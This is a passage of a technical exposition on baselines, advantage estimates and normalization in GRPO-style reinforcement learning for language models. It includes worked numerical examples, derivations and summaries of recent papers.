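A trainer doesn't know a prompt's value and has to estimate it. Huang and colleagues describe a common method that uses the mean reward of the entire batch, which mixes easy prompts with hard ones. Sampling several rollouts per prompt avoids this. Kool, van Hoof and Welling, in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, pointed out that the other samples for the same input provide an unbiased baseline. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, this *leave-one-out* baseline is

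$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The lemma covers it because the model generates the other rollouts independently.

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, which includes the rollout's own reward. That reward depends on the steps in the rollout, so the lemma doesn't apply directly. But the violation is harmless, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove it in two lines. The group's total reward is $R_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, and dividing by $G$ to get $\bar R$ and subtracting the result from $R_i$ gives

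$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

Subtracting the group mean therefore multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, which is 1/2 for groups of two, 7/8 for groups of eight and 63/64 for groups of 64. With a fixed group size, a slightly higher learning rate compensates. GRPO's original form also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which does change the average update.

With rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick's algebra also shows what a group contributes. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the centered update is

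$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,\big(\bar S_{+} - \bar S_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar S_{+}$ is the average of the correct rollouts' total scores and $\bar S_{-}$ is the same average for the wrong ones. Adding a constant to all the rewards would change nothing. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches a related result by treating the update as a U-statistic, which here is an average over all pairs of rollouts in a group. It also proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an "oracle" algorithm that subtracts the true value. The value in question is the prompt's, however, and not that of each later prefix.

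The theorems in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) apply only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues state that the error averages to zero when all groups are included, so their result does not contradict this, despite the title.

For example, suppose a prompt has a success rate of 0.1 and the groups have eight rollouts. Subtracting the prompt's true value would give correct rollouts a coefficient of 0.9 and wrong ones −0.1. With the group mean, correct rollouts average 0.7875, which is 7/8 of 0.9, and wrong rollouts average −0.0875, which is 7/8 of −0.1. Wrong rollouts in mixed groups average about −0.168, but 48% of wrong rollouts are in groups with no correct answer, where the coefficient is zero. Yang and colleagues adjust the coefficients according to difficulty and report better results on five mathematics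 benchmarks. Since the average update already had no bias in direction, the improvement probably comes from giving some prompts more weight.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to the group mean for another reason. In roughly half of all groups, the mean falls below the prompt's true value, which inflates every coefficient. If rewards are graded, a failed rollout can even get a positive coefficient because the rest of the group did worse. They therefore keep the baseline at or above a fixed threshold for correctness.

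Under the plain group mean, neither problem affects the average update, but the threshold does. When it applies, including the rollout's own reward in the mean no longer shrinks all coefficients by the same factor. With rewards of 1 and 0, a threshold of 0.5 and groups of two, a nearly impossible prompt gets about twice the weight of a nearly certain one. Applying the threshold to the leave-one-out mean would have kept the average update exact. Garg and colleagues want the bias, however, to protect against overfitting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate candidate solutions. The version trained on code did better on mathematics than its GRPO counterpart, and the version trained on mathematics did better on code than its counterpart.

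### Critics used only for subtraction

A critic can supply a separate baseline for every prefix. If $\hat V(s_t)$ is its prediction, the coefficient of step $t$ is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, so steps in the same rollout no longer share one coefficient. With an accurate critic, a sound setup and the careless step after it get coefficients of +0.5 and +0.2 if the answer is correct, and −0.5 and −0.8 if it is wrong. The careless step's average coefficient is 0.65 × 0.2 − 0.35 × 0.8 = −0.15, which is its true advantage.

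Subtracting an inaccurate critic's prediction makes the update noisier but does not bias it, because the prediction still depends only on the prefix. The critic's errors can bias the update under bootstrapping, where its prediction replaces part of the reward.

Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, extend the same result to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many rounds, each counted as a step. They prove that the gradient is exact whether each round is given the final reward or that reward minus a separate value for the round. To estimate the value of a half-filled text, they fill in the remaining gaps at once with the most likely tokens and score the result. This estimate can be poor, but it is a valid baseline because it depends only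 on the current text.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested how much a better critic helps by training a 4-billion-parameter model with three baselines: the group mean, an ordinary critic, and a "privileged" critic with extra information. For logic puzzles and sudoku, the extra information was the correct answer. For a task about predicting what programs do, it was the other three rollouts in the group and their rewards. The privileged critic did best in every setting. The ordinary critic beat the group mean on the logic puzzles but did slightly worse on the program task. Privileged information helped most on sudoku, probably because judging a half-filled grid without the solution is nearly as hard as solving it. All three baselines leave the direction of the average update unchanged, so the differences can't come from a better target, and the researchers attribute them to lower variance.

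A critic can still introduce bias if the trainer fits it to the current rollouts before using it as their baseline. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) warn in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that a powerful enough network can memorize the batch, so that its predictions match the observed rewards and every coefficient becomes zero. The risk is high for language models because most long prefixes occur in only one rollout, which leaves only one reward to memorize. Updating the policy before the critic avoids the problem.

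### Baselines that depend on the step

Subtracting a prediction $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ that takes the chosen step into account can remove the signal that training needs. If the prediction is perfect, so that $\phi = Q$, the coefficient $R - Q(s_t,a_t)$ averages to zero for every step, good or bad, and the average update is therefore zero.

Tucker and colleagues give the correction, which adds back the gradient of the average prediction:

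$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R - \phi(s_t,a_t)\big)\, g_t + \sum_a \phi(s_t,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[R\, g_t].$$

If the baseline doesn't depend on the step, the added sum is zero by the lemma. If $\phi = Q$, the sum equals the entire average update. In the example, the sum for careful work after a sound setup is 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.65 × 0.24 = 0.06, which matches the average update in the earlier table.

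Computing the sum requires a prediction for every possible step, including those the model did not take. This is easy when there are few possible steps, but a language model has many thousands of possible next tokens, and far more possible next paragraphs than anyone could list.

Several groups had reported that action-dependent baselines helped greatly on simulated robots, in some cases reducing variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues looked for the source of these gains in the published code. One method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main term without rescaling the correction, which biased the update. A version without this bias did no better than a standard algorithm. The largest reported reduction came from a comparison with a poorly fitted value function, and a baseline that did not depend on the action reduced the variance about as much. On these tasks, most of the avoidable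 noise came from bad value predictions. Tucker and colleagues expected action-dependent baselines to help more where a single action can decide the outcome, as some steps in a proof may.

### Positive coefficients for harmful steps

GRPO's baseline estimates the value of the prompt. Huang and colleagues note that it does not estimate the value of any later prefix. In the worked example, the prompt's value is 0.5, so careless work after a sound setup has an average coefficient of 0.65 − 0.5 = +0.15, even though it lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.65. A partial repair after a flawed setup has an average coefficient of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.20, even though it raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3.

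Even so, the average update moves both steps in the right direction. Suppose the model computes the probabilities at each prefix from one adjustable number per possible step, called its *logit*. As with a two-way choice, the logit's score is 1 minus the step's probability if the model takes the step, and minus that probability if not. Writing $c(a)$ for the average coefficient of step $a$ and $\bar c$ for the average of $c$ over all steps at the prefix, the expected push on the step's logit is

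$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big(c(a) - \bar c\big).$$

After a sound setup, the average coefficient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30, so the expected push on the logit of careless work is 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.30) = −0.06. With true advantages, which average to zero at each prefix, the expected push is the same, 0.4 × (−0.15 − 0) = −0.06. This calculation does not establish whether such a push also lowers the step's probability in a real model.

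| Step | Probability | Average coefficient with baseline 0.5 | Advantage | Expected push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 0.6 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Careless work | 0.4 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Partial repair | 0.5 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| No repair | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The two baselines produce the push of −0.06 in different ways. With the prompt-level baseline, rollouts with careless work raise its logit by 0.09 on average, and rollouts with careful work lower it by 0.16. Weighted by how often each occurs, these contribute +0.036 and −0.096, so careless work becomes less likely only because the model sometimes works carefully after the same setup and does better. With the prefix value as the baseline, the contributions are −0.036 and −0.024, so rollouts with careless work lower its logit on average even if the model samples no careful ones.

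Long prefixes rarely occur twice. If two rollouts agreed on each next token with probability 0.9, they would share their first 100 tokens about once in 38,000 pairs. A batch with 8 or 64 rollouts per prompt will therefore almost never contain two different continuations of the same long prefix. The lemma still holds because it averages over everything the policy could have written. But a real batch contains only the careless continuation or only the careful one, and training with a prompt-level baseline tends to reinforce whichever one appears.

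The comparison has to come from other prefixes. A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rollouts in which it checks its algebra on one problem affect how it handles algebra on another. If careless work receives less reward than careful work across many similar setups, the surplus reinforcement largely cancels in the shared parameters, though less so for a choice specific to one problem.

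### The bias in GRPO's coefficients

As noted earlier, the bias that Mishra and colleagues find in tasks with several rewarded turns drops out of the average update. Their calculation shows only that the bias can't exceed a limit that increases linearly with the number of turns, although they say the bias itself increases linearly. The past rewards plus the current prefix value make up a revised forecast of the total reward, and the prompt's value is the original forecast. The bias is the revised forecast minus the original, which averages to zero over rollouts at every turn. Suppose each of ten turns earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the model does. The original forecast is 5. If three of the first four turns succeed, the bias is 3 + 3 − 5 = +1, and if only one succeeds, it is 1 + 3 − 5 = −1. The standard deviation of the bias grows with the square root of the number of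 turns rather than linearly, from 1 after four turns to 1.5 after nine.

Mishra and colleagues consider GRPO exact for single-turn answers, which is right if the whole answer counts as one step. If each token is a step, as in their theorem about uniform credit, the same mismatch appears within a single answer, so additional turns don't create a new kind of error. The offset within the answer is +0.30 after a sound setup and −0.30 after a flawed one.

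Their criticism has more force for single updates, where the offset cannot cancel. In the example, using 0.5 instead of 0.8 after a sound setup raises the variance by only about a third, but the increase can be much larger. If a prompt has a value of 0.1 and the model has reached a prefix with a value of 0.99, the prompt-level baseline gives nearly every later step a coefficient of +0.9, even when the step makes no difference. The average squared coefficient is about 80 times what it would be with the prefix value as the baseline.

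They also measured the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics. With groups of two, four or eight rollouts, individual rollouts' contributions to the gradient lay mostly along about two directions in parameter space. Larger groups still sped up learning. The measurement fits their account but doesn't test it, since they leave open whether token-level baselines would spread the gradient over more directions.

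### Effects beyond variance

All of this applies to a single update. Over a whole training run, two baselines that give the same average update can lead to different policies, because each update changes the policy that generates the next rollouts.

Chung and colleagues showed this while ruling out variance as the explanation. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the variance-minimizing value give the same variance. They tested both on a task with three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. All 15 runs approached the best action when the baseline was 0.5 above that value, but some runs settled on the action worth 0.7 when it was 0.5 below.

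A low baseline makes most coefficients positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behavior. A high baseline makes most coefficients negative and pushes the policy toward actions it has not just tried, which slows convergence but makes the policy less likely to get stuck. They prove that training on this task can end in a suboptimal policy even with the variance-minimizing baseline, while training with a higher-variance baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1. They found a similar pattern in a simulated four-room building, where agents with low baselines tended to settle for poorer goals or reach none.

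*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that without a baseline, an action that the policy happens to sample repeatedly can approach probability 1 exponentially fast, leaving a real chance that the policy never tries anything else. Subtracting the true value shrinks the coefficient as the action comes to dominate, because the expected reward approaches that action's own reward. The probability of all other actions then falls no faster than in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates, so the policy keeps trying them. The paper proves that this version reaches the best policy, although the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. Escaping a bad start can take a very long time. One simulation that began with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best of 20 actions needed about eight million updates to escape.

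Both papers study *natural* policy gradients. In these small problems, natural gradients divide each coefficient by the probability of the sampled action, so sampling a rare action can change the policy drastically. Most language-model training uses ordinary gradients and large batches. Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary gradients converge to the better action in a two-action task, but they found that runs with a negative baseline could stay stuck for a long time.

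Evidence from language models is mixed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared GRPO's group mean with constant baselines of 0 and 1 on science questions, using fresh rollouts for every update. All three reached similar single-attempt accuracy, whether training used 8 questions or 1,024. But Garg and colleagues cite experiments in which learning only from correct rollouts made solutions less diverse, while learning only from wrong ones improved the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. One would expect low and high baselines to differ in this way, and a test of single attempts could easily miss the difference.

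## Whether a step with positive advantage gains probability

On average, the update changes a step's logit in proportion to $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$, so the logit rises exactly when the step's advantage is positive. A step that raises the chance of success therefore becomes more likely if there are only two possible steps, but it can become less likely if there are three or more. This can happen even with the exact gradient, because the step's probability also depends on the other logits. In a language model, it depends on everything else in the update too, since all steps share the same parameters.

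### One prefix with its own logits

The simplest case is a prefix with one independent logit $z_a$ for each possible step. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the two derivatives needed here. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $z_a$ is $\pi(a)A(a)$ times the frequency with which the policy reaches the prefix. That frequency is the same for every step at the prefix, so the learning rate $\eta$ can absorb it, and one update changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$. Raising $z_b$ by a small amount changes $\log \pi(a)$ by $1-\pi(b)$ times that amount if $a$ and $b$ are the same step, and by $-\pi(b)$ times that amount if they are not. Adding up the effects of all the logits gives, to first order,

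$$\Delta \pi(a) \approx \eta\,\pi(a)\Big[\pi(a)A(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)^2 A(b)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the step's own push, and the sum is the average push at the prefix, weighted by the steps' probabilities. A step gains probability only if its push is above this average. The pushes add up to zero, but their weighted average usually isn't zero, because more probable steps count for more.

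The claim holds when there are two options. If one step has probability $p$ and push $u$, the other has push $-u$, and the average push is $pu - (1-p)u = (2p-1)u$. The bracket for the first step is $u - (2p-1)u = 2(1-p)u$, which has the same sign as $u$. The worked example has two options at every prefix, so the problem could not appear there.

A step with positive advantage also gains probability when all steps are equally likely, since the average push is then zero. The step with the largest push always gains probability, because its push is above the average.

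### A good step that loses probability

Suppose a model can continue a solution in three ways. It tries a familiar method 90% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.6, guesses 9% of the time and never succeeds, and tries an unusual method 1% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.7. The value of the prefix is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.547. If the push on each option is its probability times its advantage, the average push, weighted by probability, is 0.0385.

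| Step | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Push | Push minus average | Probability after one update with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.90 | 0.6 | +0.053 | +0.0477 | +0.009 | 0.908 |
| Guess | 0.09 | 0.0 | −0.547 | −0.0492 | −0.088 | 0.082 |
| Unusual method | 0.01 | 0.7 | +0.153 | +0.0015 | −0.037 | 0.0096 |

The unusual method has the largest advantage but loses almost 4% of its probability. The update still raises the expected reward from 0.547 to about 0.552.

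Most of the unusual method's loss comes from the penalty on guessing. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that a negative update on one token raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains the most. Here the penalty raises the familiar method's logit 90 times as much as the unusual method's. With true advantages as coefficients, the penalty contributes −0.035 to the bracket for the unusual method. Reinforcing the familiar method contributes another −0.004, and reinforcing the unusual method adds back only 0.003.

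A step with negative advantage can also gain probability. If the three success rates were 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the unusual method would be the worst option, with an advantage of −0.135. Its bracket would still be positive, at +0.024, because the update would take probability mainly from the familiar method.

Even a step that always succeeds can lose probability. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a softmax policy with two equally rewarded actions and finds that the more likely one can crowd out the other. Suppose two steps always lead to a correct answer and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, while a third step always fails. Both good steps have an advantage of +0.3, but their brackets are +0.132 and −0.018, so the less likely one loses probability.

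With exact gradients and independent logits, such losses are temporary if a single option is best. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy converges to that option, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The constant in this bound depends on the best option's lowest probability during training, which can be very low. Their result for three options implies that the unusual method, which starts out a ninth as likely as guessing, stops losing probability once it is three times as likely. With a learning rate of 1, its probability falls to about 0.0014 over roughly 2,000 updates, then takes more than 5,000 further updates to return to 0.01.

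In their example, the options had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The policy needed more than 7,000 updates to escape the second-best option. When the first two starting probabilities were swapped, it came close to the best policy within 100 updates. By the formula above, the best option in the slow run gains probability at first, while the worst option still dominates, and begins to lose it only after the second-best has become common. A step with the same reward can therefore gain probability at one stage of training and lose it at another.

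*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that some sensitivity to the starting point is unavoidable when a softmax policy follows the gradient of an expected reward. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows that with many successive choices, the delay can be far longer than in these examples, so a loss of probability that is temporary in theory can easily last longer than a training run.

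### The natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient makes the inference from positive advantage to increased probability valid for independent logits. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed it as the direction of steepest improvement when distance depends on the structure of the policy rather than the size of the parameter change. He showed that it moves toward the best available action rather than just a better one.

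For independent logits, the natural gradient divides each push by the step's probability, which leaves the advantage alone. Each logit then changes by $\eta A(a)$, and the new probability is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\, e^{\eta A(a)}}{\sum_b \pi(b)\, e^{\eta A(b)}}.$$

The average advantage at a prefix is zero, so to first order $\log\pi(a)$ changes by $\eta A(a)$. A small update therefore makes every step with a positive advantage more likely. In the example with three options and $\eta = 1$, the probability of the unusual method rises from 0.01 to about 0.0115, and the probability of guessing falls from 0.09 to about 0.051.

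With a larger update, the denominator is slightly greater than 1, so a step needs an advantage slightly above zero to gain probability. In this example the denominator is about 1.013, and the advantage would have to exceed roughly 0.013. The step with the largest advantage gains probability at any learning rate. Mei and colleagues credit Agarwal and colleagues (2019) with proving that this method converges to the best policy at a rate of $1/t$.

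Computing an exact natural gradient for a language model would require solving a system of equations with one unknown per parameter, and the model may have billions of parameters.

### Steps that share parameters

In a language model, no step has a logit of its own that training can adjust separately. If the update adds up the scores $g_k$ of all the steps in a batch, each multiplied by its coefficient $c_k$, then the log-probability of step $j$ changes by approximately

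$$\Delta \log \pi_j \approx \eta \Big( c_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} c_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle \Big).$$

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for individual tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar one for whole solutions. The first term is the effect of the step's own coefficient and has the same sign as that coefficient. The second is the effect of every other step in the batch, each in proportion to the inner product of its score and this step's score. If the inner product is positive, reinforcing the other step makes this one more likely, and penalizing the other step makes this one less likely.

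The example with three options is a special case because the scores of guessing and the unusual method have a large positive overlap, about 0.72. They overlap because raising the probability of either one means lowering the logit of the familiar method. Penalizing one therefore also penalizes the other.

To find out which tokens affect each other in real models, Cheng and colleagues approximated the overlap using only the model's last layer, which makes it a product of two factors. The first measures how similar the model's internal states are at the two positions, and the second depends on the predicted probabilities. For two occurrences of the same token, the second factor is $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$, which is large only if the model gave the token a low probability both times. For different tokens, it is usually close to zero.

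They tested this by leaving selected tokens out of an update and checking how another token's probability changed. Randomly chosen tokens had raised that probability in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance, while uncertain occurrences of the same token had raised it in about 75%. The approximation is rough, though, since updating only the last layer moved a token's probability in the same direction as updating the full model only about 70% of the time.

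Training depends on comparisons between different prefixes, and overlap makes these comparisons possible. But a good step can also resemble steps in failed solutions, and it is then penalized along with them.

### Correct responses that lose likelihood

If a whole response counts as one step, a correct response has a value of 1 and an advantage of $1 - V$, the highest possible. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether correct responses gain probability under GRPO. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight responses to each mathematics question, and kept only the questions that received both correct and incorrect ones. For each question, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct responses.

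The likelihood of correct responses rose only slightly on many questions and fell on some. Falls were common in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on competition problems. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong responses, the likelihood of correct ones rose much more, often several times as much. The penalties therefore caused most of the shortfall.

The affected questions tended to have wrong responses that were almost correct. One question asked how many odd numbers are among the primes below 30. A wrong response listed the primes correctly but then left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. Penalizing the whole response also penalized words that the correct responses needed, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Deng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the likelihood of correct responses grows more slowly the more closely the internal states in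 wrong responses resemble those in correct ones. A measure based on this theorem identified five or six of the ten most affected questions, compared with about two for a random choice.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It identifies a second risk factor, the disproportionately large effect of wrong responses to which the model assigned low probability.

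Penalizing incorrect responses can still be useful. On one model, training only on correct responses gave an average accuracy of 39.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens that did the most harm to correct responses, which raised average accuracy by between 0.8 and 2.4 points in five comparisons. The smaller gains are weak evidence of improvement, because one more correct answer on the smallest benchmark raises the average by almost 0.7 points. With the reduced penalty, the average update is also no longer the gradient of the expected reward.

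*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tested whether similar conflicts explain why models never learn some problems. The gradients from right and wrong rollouts came to oppose each other during training on problems that the model learned, but stayed aligned on those it failed to learn. Conflict between right and wrong responses may therefore be a normal part of successful training.

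Measurements by Cheng and colleagues fit this view. They recorded the log-probability of every token before and after GRPO updates in three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their rollout's coefficient. Correct and incorrect rollouts had very similar shares of tokens that gained and lost probability. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on correct rollouts.

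These reversals don't show that good steps lose probability, because the rollout's coefficient often has a different sign from the token's own advantage. Cheng and colleagues checked the tokens' own values by generating 256 continuations from the prefix with the token and 256 from the prefix without it. Tokens that had gained probability had higher values on average than tokens that had lost it, in both correct and incorrect rollouts. The difference was only on the order of thousandths of a probability, and it shrank or reversed when nearly all the rewards in a group were the same. The claim therefore has some support on average, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens to any single token.

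### Learning one problem at the expense of another

Because of overlap, an update on one problem can also affect solutions to others. Nguyen and colleagues used the original model to sample four solutions to each training problem, then tracked their likelihood over 500 GRPO updates. The likelihood of the correct solutions fell as training went on.

Some of this decline is expected. A model's samples have a higher average log-likelihood under that model than under any other, so any change to the model lowers the average over all its original solutions. The average over the correct solutions alone could still have risen, because if training had only removed wrong solutions, each correct one would have become more likely. GRPO instead concentrated probability on solutions that the original model already favored.

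Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate on the Minerva benchmark from 11.6% to 29.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 66.9% to 60.7%. This trade-off was common, but on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the same model solved more with many attempts after training than before. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the likelihood of correct solutions correlated with larger drops in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. This correlation is consistent with interference but doesn't prove that interference caused the model to solve fewer problems.

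A change of method during training gives a more concrete example. The original model solved some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and by the end of training the model used it almost everywhere, including on Minerva, where code had worked better at first. Minerva was not part of the training data, so code's advantage there did not affect the updates.

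*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a more drastic case from training on one problem at a time. Relearning a single problem raised its success rate from 11 to 16 out of 16 attempts, but success on a related family of problems that the model had already mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. In *POPE* (2026), adding unrelated easy problems to the training data held back progress on hard ones. Related easy problems did less damage, but progress was still slow.

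Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that a simplified model with exact gradients avoids such conflicts if the gradients of different questions are orthogonal, meaning they don't overlap. Under this condition, each question's expected success rate never falls. In their experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, the gradients were nearly orthogonal early in training but overlapped more later. Nguyen and colleagues also found that updates increasingly affected solutions outside the batch. The condition therefore becomes less realistic as training goes on. Even where it holds, the guarantee applies only to a question's overall success rate, not to each good step in its solutions.

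### What an exact gradient step guarantees

For a small enough learning rate, a step along the exact gradient raises the expected reward unless the gradient is zero:

$$J(\theta + \eta \nabla_\theta J) \approx J(\theta) + \eta\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert^2.$$

This holds for any differentiable policy, however its steps share parameters. With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is the total probability of a correct answer, averaged over the training questions. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms follow the gradient of this total or of an increasing function of it. The total can rise even if some correct solutions become less likely, or if the probability of answering some questions correctly falls.

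Most trainers use an optimizer called Adam, which rescales each parameter's update instead of following the gradient directly. As Cheng and colleagues note, Adam's first update depends almost entirely on the sign of each entry in the gradient. If the gradient is exact, this update still raises the expected reward to first order, because each parameter moves in a direction that increases it. Later updates also depend on earlier gradients and aren't guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

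A version of the claim about steps survives as well. Under an exact gradient update, the log-probability of step $t$ changes by about $\eta\, g_t \cdot \nabla_\theta J$. Multiplying this by the step's advantage, adding up over a rollout and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \Delta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \approx \eta\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert^2 \geq 0,$$

because the average of $\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, g_t$ is the gradient itself. On balance, then, probability moves toward steps with higher advantages, even when all steps share parameters. In the example with three options, this average is +0.0047 for $\eta = 1$. Guessing contributes +0.0043 by becoming less likely, and the unusual method contributes −0.00006. The inequality leaves room for such exceptions, and ruling them out for a particular step takes further conditions, such as a choice between only two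 options and no interference from other prefixes.

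## What dividing by spread or by length changes

In its original form, GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward and then divides twice: by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and by the number of tokens in the rollout. If rollout $i$ has reward $R_i$ and length $L_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, every token in the rollout gets the step coefficient

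$$c_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma\, L_i}.$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the average credit of every step at a prompt by the same positive number, so it changes only how much each prompt counts. Dividing by length changes which steps get credit, because a rollout's length depends on what the model writes after the step. A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged can then become more likely merely because the failed rollouts that contain it are long.

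### The group's spread as a multiplier

Leaving length aside for now, suppose that $k$ of the $G$ rollouts for a prompt are correct. Subtracting the group mean gives the centered update from earlier, $\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}(\bar S_+ - \bar S_-)$, where $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ are the average total scores of the correct and the wrong rollouts. The fraction in front is the variance of the group's rewards, because $k$ ones and $G-k$ zeros have a variance of $\frac{k}{G}\big(1-\frac{k}{G}\big)$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore leaves one factor of $\sigma$:

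$$\sigma\,\big(\bar S_+ - \bar S_-\big), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already written GRPO's update in the same form in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. The identity is exact for any model and any group with at least one right and one wrong answer, as long as the current model generated the rollouts.

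For groups of eight, the numbers are as follows.

| Correct rollouts | Coefficient if correct | Coefficient if wrong | Multiplier without division (σ²) | Multiplier with division (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Dividing by the spread raises the multiplier of a group with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of an evenly split group's multiplier. Lopsided groups therefore count for more relative to balanced ones, although balanced groups still have the largest multiplier.

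Bay and Yearick also describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update, which is true in their one-parameter model, where $\bar S_+ - \bar S_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of this difference varies from group to group, so $\sigma$ alone doesn't determine how far the parameters move.

### The average direction at one prompt

Let $p$ be the prompt's value, the probability that a rollout is correct. By the REINFORCE formula, its gradient $\nabla p$ is the average of the reward times the total score. Wrong rollouts add nothing to that average, so the mean total score among correct rollouts is $\nabla p / p$. Over all rollouts the mean score is zero, so the mean among wrong ones must be $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. For any given number of correct rollouts, the average difference is then

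$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar S_+ - \bar S_- \mid k\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Multiplying by $\sigma$ and averaging over $k$ gives the average update:

$$w_G(p)\,\nabla p, \qquad w_G(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}.$$

The weight $w_G(p)$ is positive and depends only on the prompt's value and the group size, so the average update at one prompt points exactly along the gradient of the success probability for any group of two or more rollouts. Davis and Recht derive this result differently, for any coefficient that depends only on whether the rollout is correct and how many of the other rollouts are correct. Thrampoulidis and colleagues correctly call GRPO's update a biased estimate of the gradient, but at a single prompt the bias affects only the size of the average update.

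The same holds for each step. A rollout's coefficient depends on its own steps only through its reward, because the model writes the other rollouts independently. On average it has one value if the rollout is correct and another if it is wrong, so the average coefficient of a step is a straight-line function of $Q$, the probability that the rollout is correct after that step. The slope is $w_G(p)$. The coefficients in every group sum to zero, so the line must cross zero at $Q = p$:

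$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid s, a] = w_G(p)\,\big(Q(s,a) - p\big).$$

In the worked example, the prompt's value is 0.5, and careless work after a sound setup has a value of 0.65. With a baseline of 0.5 and no division, the average coefficient is 0.15 for careless work and 0.40 for careful work. Dividing by the spread in groups of eight multiplies both by 1.86, to 0.28 and 0.74, so the average update still shifts probability from careless work to careful work.

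### Different weights for different prompts

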